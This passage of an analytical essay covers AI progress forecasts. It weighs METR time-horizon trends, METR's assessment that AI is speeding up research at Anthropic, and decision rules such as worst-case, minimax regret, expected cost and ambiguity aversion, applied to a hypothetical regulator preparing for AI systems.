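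The group has also changed its dates, and not only because of new data. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did, mainly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's help with research. Three months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

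### Disagreement among experts

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that a lasting dispute among experts calls for a broad probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and could double the pace of scientific and technological progress. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

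The argument's first premise is that smart, well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. If two equally good forecasters disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence. The second premise is that many of these experts are very uncertain. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks one could do much worse than to average the distributions of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, three forecasters who disagree.

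The first premise is weaker if some experts are more reliable than others. AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics, in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These milestones are similar enough that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents had not thought the question through. The group concludes that forecasters need to work out their own view. That is reasonable, but the group's own revisions show that even a carefully considered view can be unstable, and forecasters who disagree about AI will often also disagree about who is reliable.

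Experts also copy each other. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, with 25% by 2027 and 75% by 2045. But he explains in *My AI Opinions* that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and he helped to write *AI 2027*. Someone who counted him, Lifland and Kokotajlo as three votes would count much of the same reasoning three times. If every pair among $n$ experts has errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

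$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. In a reply to Ord, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that he usually states probabilities close to his own view, before deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other experts into account makes his distribution a bit wider and its median a bit later, but he doesn't think the difference matters much.

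Dependence among experts is a reason not to weight each curve by the number of experts who favor it. It doesn't justify a narrow forecast, because experts who share errors can all be wrong together, in which case the spread of their opinions understates the uncertainty. Unequal reliability could justify one, but only for someone with good evidence about which experts are reliable.

Ord's argument is about dates, though, and a broad range of dates can come from uncertainty about things other than the curve. Kokotajlo, for instance, is unsure whether full automation of coding needs an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. Ord's argument is a reason for the builder not to give any of its three cases a weight near zero, but not a reason to choose a weight of 20% over one of 40%.

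### A mixture of the three cases

A mixture forecast keeps all three curves and averages their predictions by weight. The probability that the horizon $h$ exceeds some level $x$ on a given date is

$$P(h > x) = \sum_s p_s\,P(h > x \mid s)$$

where $p_s$ is the weight of case $s$. The table applies this to the illustration that starts at 16 hours, where the three cases reach 340, 1,020 and 6,600 hours in month 24. The first, third and fourth rows use the weights from the opening example of the data center. The second takes the 44% chance of a change that Lindy's law gives for a trend dating from 2024, and divides it equally between the other two cases, for want of a better rule.

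| Flattening / steady / accelerating | Mean, month 12 (hours) | Mean, month 24 (hours) | Median, month 24 (hours) | Chance of over 2,000 hours in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 127 | 1,860 | 1,020 | 20% |
| 22% / 56% / 22% | 132 | 2,100 | 1,020 | 22% |
| 10% / 50% / 40% | 141 | 3,180 | 1,020 | 40% |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 153 | 4,860 | 6,600 | 70% |

The weights hardly matter in month 12, when the highest mean is 20% above the lowest, but by month 24 the highest mean is 2.6 times the lowest. The median stays at 1,020 hours in the first three rows and then jumps to 6,600 because the table treats each curve as exact. With realistic errors around each curve, the median would change more gradually.

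The mean is a poor summary of such a mixture. In the first row, the mean for month 24 is 1,860 hours, which is not close to the forecast in any of the three cases. The accelerating case has a fifth of the weight but contributes 71% of that mean. In month 36, the accelerating curve reaches 60 million hours, so a weight of just 1% would put the mean above 600,000 hours.

Changes in the weights also affect the mean unevenly. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the steady case to the accelerating one raises the month-24 mean by about 560 hours, while moving ten points from flattening to steady raises it by only 68. But a builder worried about a half-empty site would care most about the second change.

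## Evidence that can tell the curves apart

New measurements change the weights only if the differences between the curves' predictions are large compared with the measurement error. In the illustration, where all three cases start at 16 hours, the differences are too small to be much use for the first year but grow quickly after that.

### What one measurement is worth

METR's 95% interval for one of the longest horizons it has reported ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose the errors are log-normal, so that the logarithm of the measured horizon follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the true one. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, which gives a standard deviation of

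$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(55/8.5)}{3.92} = 0.476$$

Let $d$ be the difference between the natural logs of two curves' predictions for some month. If one of the two curves is right, the log of the likelihood ratio in its favor is on average

$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Because the gap is squared, doubling it is worth as much as taking four independent measurements instead of one.

In month 18, the steady curve reaches 362 hours and the accelerating one 817, so $d$ is 0.81 and the average is 1.46. Since $e^{1.46}$ is 4.3, a typical measurement would favor the correct curve by about 4 to 1. The table shows the same calculation for other months and for the flattening case.

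| Month | Accelerating horizon as a multiple of steady | Typical likelihood ratio, accelerating against steady | Chance that the measurement favors the wrong one | Typical likelihood ratio, flattening against steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 49% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39% | 1.1 |
| 18 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 2,200 | 2.5% | 15 |

The adviser who gives steady growth 40% and acceleration 20% favors steady growth by 2 to 1. If acceleration is right, a typical measurement in month 12 would lower those odds to 1.7 to 1, which would hardly change anyone's plans. A typical measurement in month 18 would make acceleration about twice as likely as steady growth. One in month 24 would nearly settle the question, but the data center is due to open by then.

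Real data will do worse than this, because the calculation treats both curves as known exactly. If today's 16 hours is as uncertain as the later measurement, and the two errors are independent, the expected log likelihood ratio halves. The month-24 figure then drops from 2,200 to 47. (Errors that both measurements share would cancel, so the true loss is probably smaller.)

An unknown slope weakens the evidence more. Suppose a forecaster has one measurement each from today, month 12 and month 24, and chooses the starting point and slope that give the steady line its best fit. A line with a doubling time of 2.8 months then comes within a factor of 1.6 of the accelerating curve at all three dates, and the typical likelihood ratio is only about 2 to 1. Data from before today limit how far the slope can be adjusted, so the actual ratio should be between 2 to 1 and 2,200 to 1.

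### When the tasks run out

These calculations also assume that METR can still measure the horizon. The task set that METR described in March 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR has also warned on its online tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the illustration, the steady curve passes 30 hours in the fourth month. METR's November figure of about a work week is longer than any task in the March set, so it must depend on newer tasks, other data or extrapolation.

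METR's formula for the success curve shows that, beyond that point, pass rates do little to distinguish the steady curve from the accelerating one. With the exponent at 0.86, as in the earlier example, a model with the steady curve's month-12 horizon would pass 78% of 30-hour tasks, and one with the accelerating curve's would pass 81%. With ten such tasks, luck could easily move the pass rate by 13 percentage points, far more than the 3-point gap. In month 24 the horizons differ by a factor of 6.5, but the pass rates are 95% and 99%, and one flawed task that no system can pass would hide that difference.

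Near the limit of the task set, the estimate also depends on tasks that should not affect it. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

METR could write longer tasks, but a single attempt at a 128-hour task would take a professional more than three working weeks. Joel Becker of METR pointed out in a talk summarized by AI Engineer that, if horizons keep doubling, it will be difficult to build and check long enough tasks between evaluations. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about 14% while a tester made that one attempt.

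### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can test models that outsiders cannot use, and can examine what is driving progress as well as its results. METR had such access to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

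METR published its conclusions on November 5, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

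The wider range is the better guide because the statistical interval reflects only one way of analyzing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

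Unreleased models matter a great deal here. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that there was one sudden improvement, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace, but that this claim fails once the internal models are included. The exclusion of unreleased models could partly explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks public models from all developers, shows no such speed-up in 2026. Another reason could be that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.

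METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure very uncertain. It is more confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute had not been growing faster than before. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but METR doesn't think they are the main cause now. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it has lasted.

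METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found no sign of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. That lowers the probability of a sudden stop in 2027, but it does little to rule out the flattening case, which is only 18% below the steady one after a year. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the visit and isn't confident in the latest version.

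Outsiders cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

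For readers who have not seen the evidence, the 80% figure is expert testimony. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely METR would be to reach the same conclusion if AI had contributed little. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, since progress depends on growing compute and each further gain is harder to find. However, one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

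### Anthropic's own figures

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

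In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and capability report published with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz notes. The card for Haiku 5.5 then put it at 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because METR had data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These figures are weak evidence of acceleration, because the first is a minimum, METR's interval is wide enough to include all three, and the estimates presumably share most of their data.

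The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says that Anthropic does not think the model has met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though it calls this assessment uncertain. A stock market filing the next day says that the company has met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both can be true, because the card describes one model, while the filing relies on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The filing is mostly a forecast by a well-informed company, so it adds little new data for someone choosing between curves. Whether the acceleration factor is 1.97 or 2.03 matters for a company's safety policy, but it doesn't change the odds that the trend is steady or accelerating.

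### A jump or a continuing climb

METR's factor of 1.9 compares the average growth rate before October 2025 with the average after. The same factor would result if the growth rate had jumped once that October or if it had climbed smoothly by about 67% a year since March 2024. After a single jump, the trend would be steady again with a steeper slope, whereas a continuing climb would mean the trend is accelerating.

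The past year's data can hardly distinguish a jump in pace from a smooth climb. The smooth climb implies that scores grew about 29% faster in the second half of the year than in the first, but even for the whole year, METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. Next year's data should separate them better, because the pace would stay at 1.9 times the old one after a jump but average 3.2 times on the smooth climb. If next year's estimate has the same relative error as METR's and the two errors are independent, a typical result would favor the correct history by about 13 to 1. If METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 better reflects the error, that drops to about 4 to 1.

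An apparent jump may have a one-off cause. After an earlier jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also considered an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future gains forward but could not be repeated. METR's later findings make the compute explanation unlikely for the acceleration as a whole.

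Even AI help with research could produce a temporary boost. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). When research speeds up, the easiest ideas run out sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. A simple version of her argument is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,\frac{\sqrt{u\,N\,R}}{A^{b}}$$

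Here $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms, $N$ the number of human researchers, $R$ the compute for experiments, and $u$ the factor by which AI multiplies each researcher's work. The constant $\theta$ sets the scale, and $b$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the inputs grow at constant rates $g_u$, $g_N$ and $g_R$, efficiency eventually grows at the rate

$$\frac{g_u+g_N+g_R}{2b}$$

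If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops improving as an assistant, $g_u$ is zero and progress gradually returns to its old pace. If $u$ keeps doubling at a constant interval, progress settles at a faster but steady pace. If staff and compute grow as before, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating only if $u$ doubles at ever shorter intervals. This could happen, because better models make better assistants, but a year of doubled progress doesn't show that it is happening.

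Cotra uses a similar model to estimate $u$. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so she assumes they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Labor is only one input to algorithms, so that speedup takes a four- to ninefold increase in labor. She guesses that $u$ is now about 10, allowing for the easy ideas already used up. She notes that staff reports give a similar figure, about 12. But her estimate of "maybe ~10x" is loose enough to agree with a wide range of survey results.

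### Whether staff reports can measure AI's help

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack. Staff had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Taken literally, these reports mean that $u$ doubled in that time, which is the kind of growth that matters in the equation. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. In a separate survey of AI users, METR (2026) named a more general weakness, that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

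Experiments can also miss growth in AI's benefits. In an update on its work measuring how much AI speeds up software developers, METR (2026) found that its data systematically lacked the tasks on which AI would help most. It considers its estimate of the speedup a likely lower bound. As AI improves and developers expect more from it, the missing tasks will matter more, so the study could show a constant speedup while the true one was growing.

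Counts of finished work don't depend on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who led the original time-horizon study, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

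Better estimates of $u$ could still change forecasts quickly, because people already disagree about its present value and don't have to wait until 2028 to resolve this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the disagreement especially tractable. Its author would expect advanced AI much sooner if the benefit proved far larger than he thinks, and he guesses that some Anthropic staff would expect advanced AI later if the benefit proved far smaller.

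### Revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project twice moved its forecast toward earlier dates in 2026. These revisions usefully summarize how informed people interpreted the new data, but they are not further evidence. Someone who has already taken METR's time horizons into account would count them twice by also adjusting for a forecast based on them.

METR's report gives more reason to doubt those dates. Mowshowitz says that a twofold speed-up has arrived several months earlier than in the group's scenario *AI 2027*, and Cotra thinks the finding points to much shorter timelines than the group has projected, though she calls her own extrapolation to superintelligence within a year naive. Reaching one milestone early is good evidence against a slow version of the scenario. It is much weaker evidence for the scenario's later part, where each improvement speeds up the next, because a one-off jump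 would reach the milestone just as early.

Failed predictions can be more informative than revised ones. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These failed predictions are evidence against theories of progress that predicted little help from AI. The strength of that evidence depends on whether METR is right to attribute the acceleration to AI, which is the part of its work that outsiders can check least.

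### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, by contrast, uses company data to argue that AI is improving much more slowly in real work at OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. He also estimates that it handles far shorter tasks there than benchmarks imply.

A large gap does not necessarily mean slower growth. A factor of 33, Naam's figure for OpenAI, is about five doublings, so performance on real work could trail the benchmarks by a constant 20 months and improve just as fast. The gap would show slower growth only if it widened over time on comparable tasks. Comparable tasks are hard to find inside a company because employees give AI harder work as it improves. If they always chose tasks the current model could barely manage, the success rate would stay flat however fast the models improved.

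The benchmarks have the opposite weakness. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers. But METR also saw signs that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than real-world impact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark progress is mostly an illusion. Naam's data are a good reason to doubt that a nine-hour benchmark horizon means nine hours of useful work, but they are less convincing as evidence about the shape of the curve.

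His measure could settle the growth question fairly soon if a company kept a fixed sample of real tasks and tested each new model on it. A horizon that starts at his 16 minutes for OpenAI would reach 128 minutes in a year if it doubled every four months, and 45 minutes if it doubled every eight. If the measurement error were the same as METR's, a typical result would favor the correct doubling time over the other by about 11 to 1. A data center's builder would care more about this result than about METR's next horizon, because its customers pay for real work.

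### A slowdown by choice

Anthropic may also change the trend being measured. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also reports that the company waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop future models, except in safety work.

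If the delay removes six full weeks of progress, a pace of 1.9 would measure about 1.5 over half a year, and a reader who didn't account for the delay could mistake that for the start of flattening. The smooth climb would average 2.8 over the same half-year but would measure 2.1, close to an unchanged pace. Research continues during the delay, so the real effect should be smaller. Separately, the pause in releases would cause public measures to miss models that the company is already using internally.

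### What to watch first

Ranked by how soon they could shift the odds, these observations look the most useful:

1. Algorithmic progress inside the leading companies, measured every few months. If AI's help is compounding, algorithms should improve faster from one quarter to the next, without any faster growth in compute. METR has already seen such data at Anthropic, so a second visit could reveal a change by spring 2027, but the public might again get only the conclusion.

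2. AI contributions to model training that need no human direction. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of this kind to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". If such contributions became routine in 2027, AI's help would probably be growing fast enough for acceleration to continue. If they were still rare at the end of the year, a one-off jump would be more likely.

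3. AECI scores for models trained after October 2026, including unreleased ones. A half-year reading near 2.8 times the old pace would favor a continuing climb, and one near 1.9 a jump, after correcting for deliberate delays. A full year of data would be much more reliable than six months.

4. Success on a fixed sample of real work. This could show within a year whether useful work is improving at the benchmarks' pace or at half of it.

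5. Growth in capability compared with growth in compute. If capability slows while compute keeps growing at its old rate, and nobody has slowed development on purpose, a ceiling becomes more likely. If both slow together, a shortage of compute is the simpler explanation. Neither pattern is likely to be clear before 2028.

6. METR's time horizon, measured with much longer tasks. It has the longest public record, but even with perfect knowledge of the curves, one measurement would favor the right one by only about 4 to 1 in month 18, which is spring 2028.

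## Decision rules for disputed probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing an action while advisers still disagree about the probabilities. These rules can lead to different actions even when the costs are the same.

Suppose a regulator is deciding how much to prepare for the AI systems of 2028, for example by hiring people to test them and protecting public computer networks. The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units, and include both the spending and any harm it fails to prevent.

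| Preparation | Accelerating | Steady | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Partial | 45 | 15 | 8 |
| None | 100 | 30 | 0 |

Full preparation costs 30 units and prevents all the harm. Partial preparation costs 8 but leaves 7 units of harm in the steady case and 37 in the accelerating case. Without preparation, the harm is 30 in the steady case and 100 in the accelerating case.

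In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) note that nearly all researchers agree to start by discarding any option if another is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. This rule would eliminate a plan costing 50, 35 and 30, because full preparation never costs more. The three options in the table all survive, since each is the cheapest in one case. Dominitz and Manski write that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ones.

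### The worst-case rule

The most cautious rule looks only at the highest cost each option could have and chooses the option for which it is lowest. With $C(a,s)$ for the cost of action $a$ in case $s$, as before, this is

$$\min_a \max_s C(a,s)$$

The highest possible cost is 30 with full preparation, 45 with partial preparation and 100 with none, so the rule selects full preparation. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule, which is usually called maximin because he and others wrote it in terms of payoffs. It needs no probabilities, and it guarantees that the cost will not exceed 30 whichever curve is right. This matters to anyone who could not survive a larger loss, such as a company that would go bankrupt at 45. The rule also suits a contest against an opponent who sees your choice and then does the most damage possible, but the regulator faces no such opponent, since nobody is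 choosing the curve of AI progress to hurt it.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, criticized the rule's pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Suppose that partial preparation led to a loss of 31 in the accelerating case and none in the other two. The worst-case rule would still select full preparation, which means losing 30 units in two cases to save one unit in the third. If losses near 30 are much harder to bear than small ones, as a defender of the rule could say, the table should already show a bigger difference between 30 and 31.

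The rule's result also depends on which cases the regulator includes. If the regulator leaves out the accelerating case, the highest costs become 30, 15 and 30, and the rule selects partial preparation. Suppose instead that the regulator adds a fourth case, an AI catastrophe that costs 500 units and that no preparation could prevent. The highest costs are then 530, 508 and 500, and the most cautious rule selects no preparation, because preparing would only add to the cost of the catastrophe.

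Puppe and Schlag (2006) offer a partial solution. They show that ignoring some cases doesn't violate the conditions that the mathematician John Milnor used in 1954 to characterize the worst-case rule, as long as the payoffs in those cases are always worse than in all the others. The catastrophe meets this requirement, since it costs at least 500 under every option and no other cost in the table exceeds 100. The result doesn't apply to a disaster whose costs overlap with those of ordinary cases.

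Another reply is to consider only realistic cases. In a discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant agrees that planning around "hyper-unrealistic worst cases" would be counterproductive, and suggests selecting scenarios with a mix of formal methods and judgment. Dominitz and Manski want a list of cases that neither rules out possibilities without good reason nor ignores credible information. They admit that calling the list "realistic" only moves the vagueness to another word. Excluding a case as unrealistic also requires judging its probability, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

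People who use worst-case reasoning in AI policy usually argue that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If powerful AI comes early, a late start could mean dangerous systems without safeguards. If it comes late, an early start still provides useful testing capacity and technical staff. On the other hand, premature rules can favor large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations lost as a result. Taken to extremes, worst-case reasoning can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

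The table has this asymmetry too. Doing nothing is 70 units worse than full preparation if progress accelerates, while full preparation is 30 units worse than doing nothing if progress flattens. So full preparation is better on average than doing nothing even if flattening is twice as likely as acceleration, but not if it is three times as likely. The asymmetry makes the probabilities less important, but the regulator still needs a rough idea of them.

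### The regret rule

Savage suggested judging each option against the best that the decision maker could have done. Regret is the extra cost of an action compared with the best action for the case that turns out to be true:

$$R(a,s) = C(a,s) - \min_b C(b,s)$$

The rule then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. The lowest costs in the three cases are 30, 15 and 0, so the regrets are:

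| Preparation | Accelerating | Steady | Flattening | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Partial | 15 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| None | 70 | 15 | 0 | 70 |

Under minimax regret, partial preparation is the best choice. It is never more than 15 units worse than what the regulator would have chosen with perfect foresight, while full preparation could be 30 units worse. Manski has long defended the rule because the largest regret measures how much worse an action could turn out than the best choice. The rule also works better with the unavoidable catastrophe. Those 500 units are part of every option's loss, so they cancel out when regret is calculated, and partial preparation is still the best choice.

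The regret rule also has a weakness: adding an option that nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan that reorganizes the whole agency around very fast progress, and it costs 5 units if progress accelerates and 60 otherwise. The lowest cost in the accelerating case falls from 30 to 5, so each original plan's regret in that case rises by 25.

| Preparation | Accelerating | Steady | Flattening | Largest regret |
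|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Partial | 40 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| None | 95 | 15 | 0 | 95 |
| Reorganization | 0 | 45 | 60 | 60 |

Adding the new plan changes the rule's choice from partial to full preparation, even though the new plan isn't chosen and the costs of partial and full preparation haven't changed. Economists call this menu dependence. The worst-case rule and expected cost don't have this problem, because they score each option independently.

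Defenders of the rule can reply that it is meant to compare each choice with the best available option. If acceleration can be handled for 5 units, then paying 45 is a bigger missed opportunity than it seemed. That explains why the regrets grow, but it is a weak reason to switch, because partial preparation still costs 15 units less in the steady case and 15 more in the accelerating one.

Menu dependence could allow manipulation. A group that wants full preparation could propose an extravagant plan, knowing that the regulator will reject it. But the plan changes the result only if the regulator believes it would cost less than 15 in the accelerating case, and the regulator can check that figure. An option that another option beats or ties in every case can never change the result, because it doesn't reduce the lowest cost in any column. Fixing the menu in advance would also help.

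It isn't always clear what belongs on the menu, especially when a decision has several stages. Suppose that the reorganization had to begin in 2025 and is no longer possible. If the regulator keeps it on the menu anyway, the rule selects full preparation. Otherwise, it selects partial preparation. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) find that counting lost opportunities explains some commonly observed behavior. They also give conditions under which counting them leads to a form of dynamic consistency, which roughly means that people who follow the rule will stick to their own plans.

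Like the worst-case rule, the regret rule can select a different option depending on which cases the regulator includes. If a more extreme form of acceleration raised the cost of partial preparation above 60, the regret for partial preparation would exceed 30 and the rule would select full preparation. The two rules can also agree. With the costs given earlier for the data center, both select the medium site, whose highest cost is 40 and whose largest regret is 15.

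### The expected-cost rule

The expected-cost rule from the opening example weights each cost by the probability of its case. It can select any of the three options in the table.

| Weights: accelerating / steady / flattening | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | **30** | 32.3 | 69 |
| Equal | 30 | **22.7** | 43.3 |
| 2% / 18% / 80% | 30 | 10.0 | **7.4** |

The main argument for this rule also comes from Savage. As Halpern and Leung recount, he and, later, Anscombe and Aumann gave expected-utility theory its foundations. Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions of consistency acts as if they were maximizing expected utility for some set of probabilities. (If the costs measure how bad each outcome is, that amounts to minimizing expected cost.)

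One of the conditions is that when two options cost the same in some case, the size of that shared cost should not affect the choice between them. Full preparation and no preparation both cost 30 in the steady case. If they both cost 200 there instead, the differences between them would stay the same. But the worst-case rule, which preferred full preparation to none, would now rate them equal, which an expected-utility theorist would consider a mistake.

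Savage's result implies that a consistent person has some set of weights, but it doesn't determine which set. Three advisers who each hold one of the three sets in the table are all consistent, yet they recommend three different actions. Forecasters can narrow the weights with evidence and priors, but as discussed earlier, this leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers who must put a probability on every assumption often have little credible basis for doing so, and that their conclusions then look more certain than they are. Their criticism concerns missing data in surveys and medical trials, where collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Collecting more data from the early part of a curve doesn't solve the forecasting problem either.

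The regulator, like the builder of the data center, doesn't need exact weights. It can compare the options' expected costs to find the weights at which the best choice changes. Full preparation can be best only if acceleration has a weight above 50%, and doing nothing can be best only if flattening has a weight above 65%. Of the four mixtures in the earlier table of forecasts, the three that give acceleration 20%, 22% and 40% favor partial preparation, and the one that gives it 70% favors full preparation.

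The thresholds also help show what a choice assumes. A regulator that accepts the costs in the table and does nothing is acting as if the probability of flattening is at least 65%, even if it says it has no view on AI progress. It could reject the expected-cost rule, but it would then have to defend another one, and neither the worst-case rule nor the regret rule selects doing nothing.

This reply fails for someone who finds weights on both sides of a threshold believable. A regulator that believes both 60% / 30% / 10% and equal weights are plausible would prepare fully under one set and partially under the other. It could average the two sets, but it would then treat a serious disagreement between experts the same as unanimous agreement on the average.

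### Ambiguity aversion

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color wins. No single set of probabilities can explain this preference. If they avoid betting on red from the unknown urn because they think fewer than half of its balls are red, they should prefer that urn when black wins. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity, and the dislike of it ambiguity aversion.

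Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that allows for different degrees of this dislike. With a finite number of possible sets of weights, it chooses the action with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_i \mu_i\,\varphi\!\left(\sum_s \pi_i(s)\,u(a,s)\right)$$

Here $u(a,s)$ is the utility of action $a$ in case $s$, which for the regulator is the negative of the cost. Each $\pi_i$ is a possible set of weights for the cases, and $\mu_i$ is the probability that it is the right set. The inner sum is the ordinary expected utility under that set. The function $\varphi$ transforms this expected utility, and the outer sum averages the results over the sets. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected cost with averaged weights. If $\varphi$ is concave (bends downward), bad expected results count for more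 than good ones, and the rule is averse to ambiguity.

Suppose the regulator is 95% confident that the adviser who gives 2% / 18% / 80% is right and 5% confident that the one who gives 60% / 30% / 10% is.

| Preparation | Expected cost, trusted adviser | Expected cost, other adviser | Average | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Partial | 10.0 | 32.3 | 11.1 | **147** |
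| None | 7.4 | 69 | **10.5** | 290 |

Without ambiguity aversion, doing nothing is the best choice by a narrow margin. Let $\varphi(x) = -x^2$, so that the regulator minimizes the average of the squared expected costs. Squaring gives the expected cost of 69 far more weight, which makes partial preparation the best choice by a wide margin.

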